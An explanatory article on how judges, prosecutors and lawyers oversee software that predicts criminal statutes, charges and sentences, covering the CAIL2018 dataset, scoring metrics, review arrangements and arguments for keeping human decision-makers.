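# Expert oversight of automated statute, charge and sentence predictions in criminal cases

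## What judgment prediction tools do, and the work of lawyers and judges

Legal judgment prediction is the use of software to forecast a court's decision from a description of the facts of the case. In criminal law, the forecast normally covers the applicable article (the provision of the criminal code that the facts fall under), the charge (the named offence of which the court would convict), and the sentence. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to statistical work in the 1950s on the US Supreme Court's "right to counsel" decisions, which had 14 cases to learn from and 14 to test on. The supply of text has since grown. China's Supreme People's Court publishes criminal judgments online, and researchers have trained models on well over a million of them.

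Courts and prosecutors' offices have since begun using prediction tools, especially in China. In most places, the rules still require a judge or prosecutor to make the decision. Engineers call this a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the machine's output takes effect. What that person has to check depends on how lawyers do the same work without software.

### From facts to sentence

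In a criminal case, lawyers start with an account of what somebody did and look for the article of law whose conditions the facts meet. That article supplies the charge and sets the minimum and maximum penalty, called the sentencing range. The court then picks a sentence within the range, considering details such as the sum of money involved or the defendant's age.

The early steps can depend on a single fact. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LegalEvolver*, give the example of a defendant who borrows the victim's phone and runs off with it. Whether this is theft or fraud depends on what the victim intended. It is fraud if the victim was tricked into giving up the phone for good, and theft if the victim meant only to lend it for a moment.

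The choice of charge can matter more to the defendant than anything that happens later. Max Hill headed the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. In *The law in action*, Hill (2023) compared two offences that a single punch might amount to: battery, which carries at most six months in prison, and assault causing actual bodily harm, which carries at most five years. CPS guidance treats grazes and minor bruising as battery, and damaged teeth or cuts that need stitches as actual bodily harm. A judgement about an injury can therefore change the maximum sentence tenfold before anyone has considered the offender's record.

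Responsibility for these choices varies. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) chooses the charge in more serious or complex cases. Its prosecutors first ask whether a conviction is more likely than not on the available evidence, and then whether the public interest requires a prosecution. Hill stressed that sufficient evidence has never led automatically to a prosecution. The jury, judge or magistrate decides guilt, and the court passes sentence.

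Textbooks contrast this with the civil-law systems of continental Europe and much of Asia, where a comprehensive code is the main source of law. Under what Cui and colleagues call the legality principle, a civil-law prosecutor who has enough evidence must in principle press charges. The opposite rule, the opportunity principle, gives the prosecutor a choice, and they associate it with common-law countries such as England and the United States. They class China as civil-law, but its prosecutors also have some choice. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three grounds on which Chinese prosecutors can decline a case: the evidence is insufficient, the conduct is not criminal (or the law excludes liability), or the suspect committed a crime that does not call for punishment. The third ground clearly involves discretion. Once a Chinese prosecutor indicts, acquittal is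 rare, and courts have acquitted in fewer than 0.1% of public prosecutions since 2010.

Trials also differ, in that a common-law jury returns its verdict without reasons, while a civil-law judge has to justify the result from the facts and the code. Feng, Li and Ng write in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that judges in mainland China follow a fixed order, settling the charge and the article on one part of the facts before turning to the part that bears on the penalty.

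This division of work matters for oversight because the same forecast supports different decisions depending on who uses it. A prosecutor who reads "theft" has to decide whether to charge the person, and with what offence. A judge has to decide whether the prosecution has proved the theft. A defence lawyer decides neither, but may use the forecast to advise a client.

### The three tasks and the CAIL2018 dataset

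Most research on criminal cases follows a format that Zhong, Xiao and colleagues set out in *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) for a Chinese competition with several hundred entrants. Given a description of the facts, the software must predict the relevant articles of law, the charges on which the court convicted, and the prison term in whole months. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes this as the dominant approach in criminal judgment prediction, though it is largely a Chinese one. In the survey by Feng and colleagues, all the work on predicting charges or prison terms was in Chinese. Research in other languages usually addressed a simpler question, such as whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation.

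The competition ran on CAIL2018, a dataset that remains the standard test. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, built it from 5.7 million criminal documents and ended with 2,676,075 cases, 183 articles and 202 charges. One of its records looks like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: fact description | A narrative of what the defendant, Hu, did |
| Output: applicable article | Article 234 of the Criminal Law |
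| Output: charge | Intentional injury |
| Output: prison term | 12 months |

Xiao and colleagues narrowed 5.7 million documents to 2.7 million cases by keeping only judgments with a single defendant. They also removed charges and articles that occurred fewer than 30 times, and the first 102 articles of the code, which they considered irrelevant to specific charges. A tool trained on this dataset therefore gets no examples of cases with co-defendants or of the rarest offences.

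Its training data also contains no dropped cases, since every case had already passed the prosecutor. To test how much this matters, Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 Chinese prosecutorial decisions and used seven language models to sort them into prosecution or one of the three kinds of non-prosecution. The models did worse at this than at naming the charge in CAIL2018 cases, although the charge task has more than 200 possible answers and this one had four. Discretionary non-prosecution was the hardest category. Good results on CAIL2018 are therefore weak evidence that a tool can be trusted to decide whether to charge.

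Another problem is that the fact descriptions come from finished judgments, so they contain the court's own account of events, which nobody has while the case is open. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) raises the same objection to many studies outside criminal law. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) concluded that only about 7% of the more than 150 papers they surveyed actually predict court decisions.

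### How a wrong article spoils the rest

The three outputs depend on one another because the article defines the offence and sets its penalty. In the simplest design, the software predicts the article first and derives the term from it. Feng and colleagues warn that deriving the term from a wrong article will probably do more harm than good.

A wrong charge can also distort the predicted sentence, as Hill's two offences, battery and actual bodily harm, illustrate. Suppose the facts describe a scratch and a small bruise, which amount to battery, but the tool predicts actual bodily harm. The predicted term will then follow the pattern of sentences for an offence with a five-year maximum. Twelve months would look ordinary for that offence, but it is double the maximum the court may impose for battery.

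Developers have tried to limit the effect of early mistakes on later predictions. A 2018 model called TopJudge feeds the facts into every stage along with the earlier predictions, so a later prediction may still be right when an earlier one is wrong. A 2021 method adds constraints that keep the predictions consistent, for example by ruling out a charge that the predicted article of law does not cover. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a more recent system in which each prediction narrows the candidates for the next.

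This kind of consistency makes errors harder for a reviewer to notice. If a wrong article has already filtered out the right charge, the tool still shows a charge that matches the article and a sentence that suits both. Agreement among the three outputs is therefore weak evidence that any of them is correct, and a reviewer should start with the article rather than the sentence.

A tool can also predict the right article and charge but the wrong prison term. When a defendant has committed several crimes, Chinese courts must set a total term that is longer than the longest single term but shorter than the sum of them all, and they may reduce it if the defendant surrendered to the police. In grading their own model, Yang and colleagues separate cases in which everything is right, cases in which only the term is wrong, and cases in which the legal classification is wrong.

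### How the software arrives at a prediction

Prediction tools come in two main types, trained classifiers and large language models.

A classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on other old cases with the outcomes hidden. Early classifiers counted words and short phrases in the facts. Later ones convert each word into a string of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings, and combine these into a numerical summary of the case. From this summary, the model scores every label on a fixed list and predicts the highest-scoring ones. Developers usually handle prison terms the same way, dividing the scale of months into intervals and treating each interval as a label. *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment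 Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024) uses 11 intervals for the whole range of penalties. A tool designed this way predicts a range, even if it displays a single number.

A judgment prediction classifier learns correlations. According to Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, mainstream models do not explicitly represent the elements of an offence, so they are prone to learning accidental patterns. The stock example is theft and robbery cases, which read much alike except that robbery involves violence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, found a related fault in language models, which may still predict guilt after an editor changes the one fact that made the conduct criminal.

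A large language model is trained to continue text, using a vast and mostly non-legal body of writing. The user supplies the facts and an instruction to name the article, charge and term, and the model writes an answer that isn't limited to a fixed list, often with reasoning attached. Newer systems also let the model search. In Yang and colleagues' LegalEvolver, the model alternates between written reasoning and queries to four collections: statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. Legal experts whose searches they examined worked in a similar way, consulting statutes and interpretations while the charge was undecided and guidelines and precedents for the sentence.

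Searching does not by itself correct a bad first guess. Yang and colleagues observe that once a model has settled on a candidate charge, its queries stay focused on that charge. In the case of the borrowed phone, a search for the elements of fraud returns law on fraud and does not lead the model to consider theft. An expert who sees a list of authorities under a prediction should bear in mind that the model may have found them by searching for its first guess.

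### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the scoring of prison terms

Accuracy is the share of cases that a tool gets right. It overstates how well a tool performs when some outcomes are far more common than others. In CAIL2018, the ten most common charges cover 79% of cases, while the ten rarest cover 0.12%. If a tool predicted "theft" for all of 1,000 cases, of which 980 were theft and 20 were robbery, it would be 98% accurate but miss every robbery.

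Macro-F1 is a score that exposes this. For each charge, count the true positives (TP, cases where the tool correctly named the charge), the false positives (FP, where it named the charge wrongly) and the false negatives (FN, where it missed the charge). Then

- precision P = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall R = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all charges, so that a charge with 30 cases weighs as much as one with 300,000. The tool that always answers "theft" gets an F1 of 0.99 for theft and 0 for robbery, hence a macro-F1 of about 0.49. A related score, micro-F1, pools the counts of all charges before the calculation, and the common charges dominate it just as they dominate accuracy.

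One of the first models that Xiao and colleagues tried on CAIL2018 had a charge accuracy of 97.6%, but its recall averaged over charges was 21.4%. The best competition entry narrowed this gap, with a micro-F1 of 0.962 and a macro-F1 of 0.836 for charges. Lu and colleagues tested general-purpose language models of early 2026 on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases, with no search allowed, and recorded macro-F1 scores for charges between 0.30 and 0.84.

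Yang and colleagues compared both types of tool on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases, drawn evenly across charges so that common charges would not dominate. The figures below are percentages. Qwen3-8B is a small language model, Qwen-Max is a much larger one, and BERT is a widely used text model, used here as a classifier.

| Tool | Article, accuracy | Charge, accuracy | Charge, macro-F1 | Prison term, accuracy |
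|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 80.6 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 60.9 | 56.9 | 34.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen-Max, answering directly | 78.8 | 76.4 | 67.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with search | 62.9 | 58.2 | 35.3 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with search and LegalEvolver training | 82.1 | 79.4 | 71.9 | 22.1 |

Training the small model on this kind of case helped a great deal, while access to search helped only slightly. Qwen-Max matched the classifier on charges but got the sentence length right only about half as often, presumably because the classifier had learned from thousands of actual sentences and Qwen-Max relied on general knowledge. Every tool in the comparison got the sentence length right in less than a quarter of cases.

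That sits oddly beside the 2018 competition, where the best entry scored almost 78 out of 100 on prison terms. The difference lies mostly in the marking. The competition gave partial credit according to the distance

d = |log(t + 1) − log(t′ + 1)|

where t is the true term in months and t′ the predicted one. A distance of up to 0.2 earned full marks, and the credit then fell in steps to zero at distances above 1. With natural logarithms, if the court imposed 12 months, any prediction from 10 to 14 counts as perfect and a prediction of 24 still earns 0.4. If the court imposed ten years, a forecast of 146 months earns full marks although it is more than two years too long. A vendor could quote either kind of figure for the same tool, so a buyer has to ask how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

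### Forecasting a court and forecasting a defendant

Much of the field evidence on how judges use machine forecasts comes from a different kind of software, risk assessment tools, which forecast what a defendant will do. In the United States, judges and parole boards consult tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment when they decide on release or punishment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) defines these forecasts as predictions of rearrest, failure to appear in court or a new conviction. *The legal prediction industry* (Bex and Prakken, 2020) calls this kind of software an "algorithmic expert" and contrasts it with an "algorithmic outcome predictor", which forecasts the court's ruling.

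The argument for distinguishing judgment prediction from judging rests on a comparison with medicine. A doctor and an image classifier assessing a birthmark have the same task, and a microscope can show which of them was right. A judge who estimates the chance of reoffending is in much the same position as a risk tool. But a judge who passes sentence makes a decision on legal grounds, and has to state them, rather than predicting what judges do.

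When a defendant is released, a forecast of whether they will appear in court can be checked against what they do, which does not depend on the forecast. (This check is unavailable for defendants who stay in jail, which is one reason it is hard to compare judges with algorithms.) A predicted sentence has no such outside check. It comes true if the judge follows it and is wrong by definition if the judge departs from it, which does not show whether the departure was a mistake.

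Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research on risk assessment into how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens to decisions when judges receive its advice. Answers to the first two questions concern rearrest and missed hearings, so they do not carry over to judgment prediction. The research on advice may still be relevant because it examines how judges respond to recommendations. It is reasonable to expect similar findings on how often judges depart from a recommendation, and whether it changes their decisions at all, when the recommendation is a charge or a sentence length.

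Even so, findings about risk scores may not apply to predicted sentences. A judge weighs a risk score alongside deterrence and retribution, but a predicted sentence is the whole decision, which the judge could simply copy, so it may well have more influence. Risk tools also use only a few recorded items, such as age and criminal history. A judge who has noticed remorse, or a gang tattoo, knows that the score leaves it out and has an obvious reason to depart from the score. It is harder to tell what is missing when a tool has processed the full description of the facts. The research also comes overwhelmingly from the United States, a common-law country, while charge and sentence prediction is concentrated in China.

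### Where the person comes in

The term "human in the loop" covers arrangements that share little beyond a person's formal power to decide. They differ mainly in when the legal expert (the judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer in the case) sees the prediction. For example, a judge might sentence a thief to nine months without seeing a prediction, while the tool predicts fourteen months.

The judge may decide on a sentence before seeing the software's prediction. In this example, the judge records nine months, then sees the software's figure of fourteen and either keeps the original figure or revises it. This guards against anchoring, the tendency for a number seen first to influence a later judgment, and it records what the judge thought unaided. It saves no work, since the judge has done all of it before the software contributes anything.

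The judge may instead review a recommendation. The file comes with the tool's recommendation of fourteen months, and the judge either accepts it or departs from it, which is called an override. This is probably what most people mean by human oversight. It saves the most time, and for the same reason it encourages automation bias, which is accepting the output without the checking that the case requires. A judge who would have chosen nine months independently may never reach that figure. An observer who later sees fourteen months in the judgment cannot tell whether the judge agreed with the recommendation or accepted it without paying attention.

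In the remaining arrangement, the judge drafts the judgment and the software compares the draft with its own forecast. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the judge gets a warning, known as a deviation alert. In the example, a threshold of three months would prompt the judge to review the draft, but a threshold of six months would not. Because the alert responds only to disagreement, it does not catch mistakes that the draft and the forecast share.

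One case can combine several of these. A prosecutor might review a recommended charge, and a judge might later receive deviation alerts when sentencing. If the prosecutor accepts a wrong charge and the court convicts on it, the sentence forecast will be based on that charge, and a sentence that fits the forecast will not trigger an alert.

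## Reasons to leave the decision with a person, and the objections

All of these arrangements take a judge's or prosecutor's time, which a court could save by adopting the forecast as its decision. The literature offers four main arguments against doing so. They differ in strength and imply different duties for the person overseeing the forecast, so it matters which of them a court relies on.

### Judges make law as well as apply it

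Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024), start from the judge's role in common-law countries, where a decided case becomes a rule for similar cases later. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A judge's job includes changing the law, by setting precedents and rereading old ones as society changes.
2. A model trained on past judgments learns the patterns in those judgments.
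3. Those patterns do not settle when the law ought to change, or in which direction.

A model of past judgments cannot do all of a judge's job. In Roe v Wade, the 1973 abortion case, for example, the US Supreme Court faced a moral dispute and a question about federal and state power, as well as a technical question about how to read the Constitution. A model of earlier judgments could at best have shown how courts had ruled until then. It might have been wrong even about that, because a judgment can stay in a dataset after a higher court has reversed it.

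The first premise is the weak point, because it is true of courts as a whole but of few individual cases. A magistrate who fines a shoplifter, for example, does not make law. Valvoda and colleagues accept that the main role of lower-court judges is to apply the law laid down by higher courts. They also describe a proposal in which software would decide cases at the lowest level, while experienced judges would hear appeals and continue to develop the law. The premise is weaker still in civil-law systems, where past decisions carry some weight but do not bind later courts. Valvoda and colleagues write mainly about common law, but most tools that predict charges and sentences are Chinese.

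The argument still partly applies to sentencing, however. The usual penalty for stealing a phone comes from thousands of ordinary decisions within the sentencing range, and it changes as judges come to see the offence as more or less serious. If judges followed forecasts, new sentences would copy old ones, the next version of the tool would be trained on those copies, and the usual penalty would stop changing until a legislature or higher court intervened. To prevent this, judges need to be free to override a forecast because they think past practice was wrong, even when the forecast describes that practice accurately. A rule that allowed overrides only for unusual facts would not be enough.

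Valvoda and colleagues find it less troubling to automate a lawyer's work than a judge's, because a lawyer's argument only has to persuade, and persuasiveness is fairly easy to measure. A defence lawyer advising a client on the likely sentence wants to know what courts usually do, and a forecast provides that directly.

### A forecast is not a legal reason

Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021), doubt that a bare forecast tells a judge anything useful. They distinguish two kinds of probability. A statistical probability covers a class of cases: for example, of all the cases in which a tool predicted theft, 90% ended in a conviction for theft. A decision probability concerns one case, and is the chance that an arbitrary rational judge would convict this defendant of theft. With that distinction, the argument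 is:

1. A tool's test results supply only a statistical probability.
2. That figure carries over to a single case only if nothing else known about the case is relevant.
3. A judge always knows more about a case than its predicted outcome.

The judge therefore can't read the forecast as the normal decision in this case. Bex and Prakken illustrate the second premise with a man called Giovanni. If 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian, and we know only his first name, then 80% is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian. That estimate is no longer sensible once we learn that his surname is Dutch.

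A statistician would reply that the 80% still matters as a starting point, which the surname then adjusts. Suppose a Dutch surname is 20 times as common among non-Italian Giovannis as among Italian ones (an invented figure). The odds that he is Italian start at 4 to 1 and fall to 4 to 20, a probability of about 17%. If only 20% of Giovannis were Italian, the same surname would bring the probability down to about 1%.

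This reply seems right, and it means that a forecast can in principle inform a judge. But to combine a forecast of fourteen months with, say, the defendant's apology in court, the judge would have to know how much more common such apologies are in cases that end in shorter sentences, among cases with the same forecast, and no judge has that figure. The judge has also read much of the material behind the forecast, and so risks counting the same facts twice. Bex and Prakken themselves note that nobody has said how a judge should combine a prediction with the particulars of a case.

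Supporters of prediction tools can argue that courts which consult forecasts will at least treat like cases alike. Bex and Prakken reply that this depends on what consistency means. If it means that any two judges would decide the same case identically, a court system can guarantee it by ordering every judge to follow one tool. The tool's measured accuracy would then rise to 100%, and its mistakes would tend to become the law. If consistency means that similar cases end similarly, the result depends on which cases the tool treats as similar. A text-based tool may treat two cases differently because of legally irrelevant wording, or miss a small difference in wording that decides the case. Predictability can also mean being able to win bets on court decisions in the long run. A gambler should use the forecast because he usually has little else to go on, but this reason doesn't apply to a judge,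 who isn't betting on the outcome.

Bex and Prakken concede that they would have no objection in principle to relying on the tool if research showed that judges make fewer mistakes by always following it than by studying each case. This concession assumes that the courts aim to minimise errors in the long run. A bank reasons this way about loans when it accepts being unfair to some applicants to reduce its overall losses. The applicant wants the bank to look at their own circumstances, and Bex and Prakken believe that most legal procedure also focuses on the individual case. The concession may never apply to sentencing, because there is no outside check by which to count mistakes in predicted prison terms.

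Bex and Prakken are more hopeful about explanations. A judge who reads a law journal article weighs its argument without asking how often the journal has been right. Bex and Prakken suggest treating a prediction tool the same way. The court would decide whether the tool is good enough to consult, and the judge would then consider only the legal argument it provides. When they wrote, most text-based predictors provided none. Language models now do, but accuracy scores for their predictions do not show whether the arguments are sound. Legal experts would have to rate the arguments, much as doctors once rated the advice of the medical program MYCIN.

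### Facts that never reach the file

Some facts that bear on guilt or sentence are never written down. A person in the courtroom should decide because they can notice such facts, which a tool that reads only the file would miss. Valvoda and colleagues make this argument about mental states such as intent, foresight and malice, which a court infers partly from how defendants and witnesses come across.

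One objection is that people can notice demeanour and still misread it. Valvoda and colleagues admit that judging mental states is hard even for people who are present. They also class this as a technical problem that better models may reduce, and recommend research on systems that process vision and sound as well as text. Widely used models already accept images and sound. An argument that rested only on demeanour would not be very strong to begin with, and it would weaken with each new generation of models.

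A better version of the argument is that a judge can ask for facts missing from the file. In the case of the borrowed phone, the file may not record what the victim thought when handing it over, because no police officer asked. A judge who sees that the choice between theft and fraud depends on this can ask the victim. A classifier cannot, and it returns a charge whether or not the fact is there. A language model could flag the gap, but somebody with authority over the proceedings would still have to get the answer.

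This argument supports leaving the decision with a person only when that person has access to more information than the tool does. A trial judge who heard the witnesses has that access. A prosecutor who decides from the case file has less of an advantage, though they can ask the police for more evidence. A reviewer who checks predictions against the same written summary the tool processed has almost no advantage, so leaving the decision with them needs a different justification.

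### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

The remaining argument concerns what a court owes the person it convicts. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, gives a demanding version in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). In outline:

1. A court's authority to bind the parties depends on reasons that are specific to the case and that the losing side can contest.
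2. Those reasons need a human author who can defend them.
3. The output of a prediction tool rests on correlations across many cases, which are not reasons specific to this one.

A person must make the decision and write the reasons. De Oliveira treats this as a condition of judicial power itself, so more accurate predictions would not remove the requirement.

The best replies attack the first two premises. Common-law juries give no reasons, yet few people think their verdicts lack authority. A judge's stated reasons also may not reveal how the judge reached the decision. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* sets out the objection that if the human mind is both biased and inscrutable, it is not obvious why we should prefer it. The paper then discusses the dangers of AI for fair trials. The third premise is now dated too. Valvoda and colleagues wrote in 2024 that legal models were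 unable to give reasons for their decisions, but current language models produce fluent reasons for almost any decision. The legal scholar Eric Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the opinions they write can be hard to tell from a judge's.

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner also said it is unclear whether the reasons a model writes drive its decisions. This concern is fair, but it does not distinguish models from judges, because by his account there is a similar gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them.

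A better reason to leave the decision with a person is that a person can be made to answer for it. If a judge writes that the victim meant only to lend the phone, the defence can attack that claim on appeal, and lawyers can quote it back in the judge's next case. The judge is also subject to the same criminal law as the defendant, which Valvoda and colleagues count as part of equality before the law. That consideration hardly applies to whoever maintains the software. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, likewise base the right to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. Posner applied the same reasoning to evenly balanced cases, in which he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it." The jury is an awkward exception because its authority seems to come from who the jurors are rather than from what they say. This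 also favours people over software, but for a different reason.

Keeping a judge involved does not guarantee that someone is answerable for the decision. Valvoda and colleagues compare a person who monitors a legal tool to the driver of a partly self-driving car, who must be ready to take over at any moment. The driver's liability for a crash at that level of automation is often uncertain. A judge who signs reasons that a model drafted may be in much the same position, and would fail De Oliveira's test because no human wrote the reasons. "The system predicted fourteen months" also fails the test, because it gives the defendant nothing to dispute.

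### Judges vary, and forecasts could vary less

Valvoda and colleagues also take the benefits of legal software seriously, and compare refusing to use it with withholding a new medical treatment. One of those benefits is consistency. The alternative to a forecast is an individual judge, and there is some evidence that judges are inconsistent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a well-known study in which the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily over a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks, although critics attribute part of that pattern to the order in which cases were heard.

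The ideal test would give one case to many judges in controlled conditions. Guillaume Zambrano, a law professor at Nîmes, reports in *The Judge Variable* that recruiting judges for this proved impractical because they tend to take offence, so he built models of them instead. He used 18,937 French appeal court rulings from 2007 to 2017 on where a child should live after the parents separated. Courts chose the mother in 67% of the rulings, the father in 22% and shared residence in the rest. A language model extracted the facts of each case in structured form, and standard classifiers then learned to predict the ruling. Zambrano trained "specialist" models on the past rulings of one judge each, and a "generalist" model on the rulings of many judges.

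The generalist model, which was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings as each specialist, reached an F1 score of 82.63%. The specialist models, each trained on one judge's rulings, did better, with the best reaching 92.85%, but they did not perform well on other judges' cases. If judges were interchangeable, the generalist should have done at least as well as the specialists. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity measurably affects the outcome.

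That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate from these figures. Differences in local caseloads could explain part of the gap. The father won in 30% of rulings in Agen and 16% in Paris, and the families may have differed as much as the judges did. It is also easier to predict a judge's rulings with a specialist model if that judge nearly always rules for the mother. Zambrano chose this field because the French Civil Code lists considerations for judges but doesn't specify how to weigh them. A criminal judge may have comparable freedom in choosing a sentence within the range, but has much less in choosing the applicable article. The study is therefore better evidence of variation in sentencing than in charges, though even for sentencing it is indirect.

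Even if sentences do vary between judges, it is unclear whether a forecast would cure the problem. If one judge gives six months for a certain theft and another gives eighteen, a model trained on both may predict about twelve, which neither judge thinks is right. Following that prediction would give everyone who committed such a theft the same sentence, which would help those who would otherwise have faced the harsher judge. But the court would be settling a disagreement about punishment by averaging, without anyone having argued for the result.

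Valvoda and colleagues observe that judges act as checks on one another because they work separately. If a hundred judges interpret a new provision independently, some will get it wrong, but their conflicting rulings can alert the appeal courts to the error. If all hundred follow the same tool, they may all make the same mistake, and no conflicting rulings would draw attention to it. Valvoda and colleagues list this concentration of power, the resulting fragility and the loss of accountability as problems that would remain even if the software performed at human level.

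### Whether a sentence near the average is correct

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared language models with 123 retired judges, who passed sentence in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the same defendants under several kinds of prompt, some with worked examples and some asking for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and the study suggests on this basis that well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges.

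The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. It treats the judges' average as a minimal standard, and reasons that a model which beats the judges even on that standard must be closer to any plausible right answer. This does not follow. Let J be the judges' average sentence, S the standard deviation of their sentences, M the sentence that a perfectly consistent model gives, and R the right sentence, all in months. The average squared distance from the right sentence is then

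- for the judges: (J − R)² + S²
- for the model: (M − R)²

In an invented example, the judges' average sentence is 60 months (J), a typical judge is 12 months from that average (S), and the model predicts 50 months (M). The model is therefore closer to the average than a typical judge is. If the right sentence is 60 months, the model's squared error is 100 and the judges' average squared error is 144. If the right sentence is 72 months, the model's is 484 and the judges' is 288. The model has the larger error whenever the right sentence is longer than about 62 months. So if the judges are slightly too lenient on average and the model is more lenient still, the judges can be closer to the right sentence despite their disagreements.

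Anyone who always gives the same moderate answer will also tend to score well on distance from an average, while people who disagree with one another cannot all be close to it. *Generative Gap Filling* reports a similar comparison on whether everyday words cover odd cases, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average response, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. There is good reason to treat the average as the right answer to that kind of question, because ordinary meaning depends on how people use words. But a criminal sentence is right if the law and the facts support it, so the average sentence can be wrong when many judges make the same mistake about either.

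The comparison does establish that the models were more consistent than the judges, at least on two short written cases. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study of real cases, also found that its models' sentences agreed well across repeated runs and across different models. Those sentences correlated strongly with the ones the courts had passed and were about as severe. A model's sentences can correlate strongly with the courts' even if it rarely predicts the exact term, and the tools tested on CAIL2018 rarely did. Because the models were scored against the courts' own sentences, a model that faithfully reproduced an unjust pattern would have scored well.

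A model that gives consistent predictions on a fixed text may change them once lawyers start to argue. *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (The Irish Times, June 2026) reported a study that found AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal* (2026) uses prompts that supply the facts, the legal issue and an argument from one side, which is closer to what a court hears than a neutral summary. If a model's answer shifts with the quality of the advocacy, two identical defendants with different lawyers may get different predictions. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which concerns the reading of contracts and statutes, calls the experimental results of those who favour language models brittle and often arbitrary. It concludes that such models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

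### A rule-bound model and sympathetic judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared what influences a model's decision with what influences a judge's, by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used four versions of a simulated appeal over international war crimes. The defendant was described either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or conflicted with it.

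OpenAI's GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Law students had shown the same pattern in the original experiment, while professional judges had shown the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model behave more like the judges. They concluded that it was a formalist, meaning that it decides by rules alone.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models are far more capable, but the formalism seems to persist. Posner said in his 2026 lecture that the pattern had held in further experiments. In one of these, on choice of law (which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute), the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

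Posner resists reading this as a victory for the models. He points to the students and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experience makes better judges, and experienced judges bend rules that students apply rigidly, then bending rules is probably part of the skill. The argument depends on the premise that experience makes better judges, but experience might equally teach judges that they can indulge their sympathies without consequence. An experiment on 31 people cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

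Sympathy is generally not legally relevant in an appeal on a point of law, and a judge who gives way to it has arguably made an error that the model avoided. In sentencing, however, the law often requires the court to consider remorse, age or hardship, and a decision-maker unmoved by them would be failing to apply the law. These experiments therefore support using a model to check the choice of article more than they support letting it influence the sentence. They also suggest that a reviewing judge could add most in cases where the rule is clear but its result looks wrong.

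### What a human judge does for public acceptance

Perceived fairness is another reason to leave the decision with a person, and it would hold even if judges and tools reached identical results. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* starts from earlier findings that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. In its experiments, ordinary people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave litigants a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret.

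In a larger project, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments (N = 7,651) on sentencing, bail and arbitration to test whether adding a person closes that gap. Participants rated a decision by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The researchers assigned participants to these conditions at random and also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief (Hermstrüwer, 2026, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*).

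Participants again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. The difference disappeared when a human was in charge of the final decision, even if the human's review was minimal.

This is a reason to keep a judge if a court wants the public to accept its decisions. The judge would be useful even without catching any errors, so the argument holds despite the objections about bias and inconsistency. But the same result also removes an incentive for courts to review forecasts properly. If people are content with a brief look, a court could keep its judges and cut the review of each forecast to a few seconds without seeming less fair. A defendant with a wrong sentence would be no better off than under the algorithm alone, and the public would have less reason to complain. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", meaning nominal oversight that lends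 legitimacy to a flawed algorithmic process.

The reassurance was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals, and Hermstrüwer reports that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did. Black Americans are over-represented among criminal defendants in the United States, so the people courts most need to convince may be among the hardest to convince by this method. Participants had also only read about the cases they rated, and a defendant who learned that a judge had approved their sentence in seconds might feel differently.

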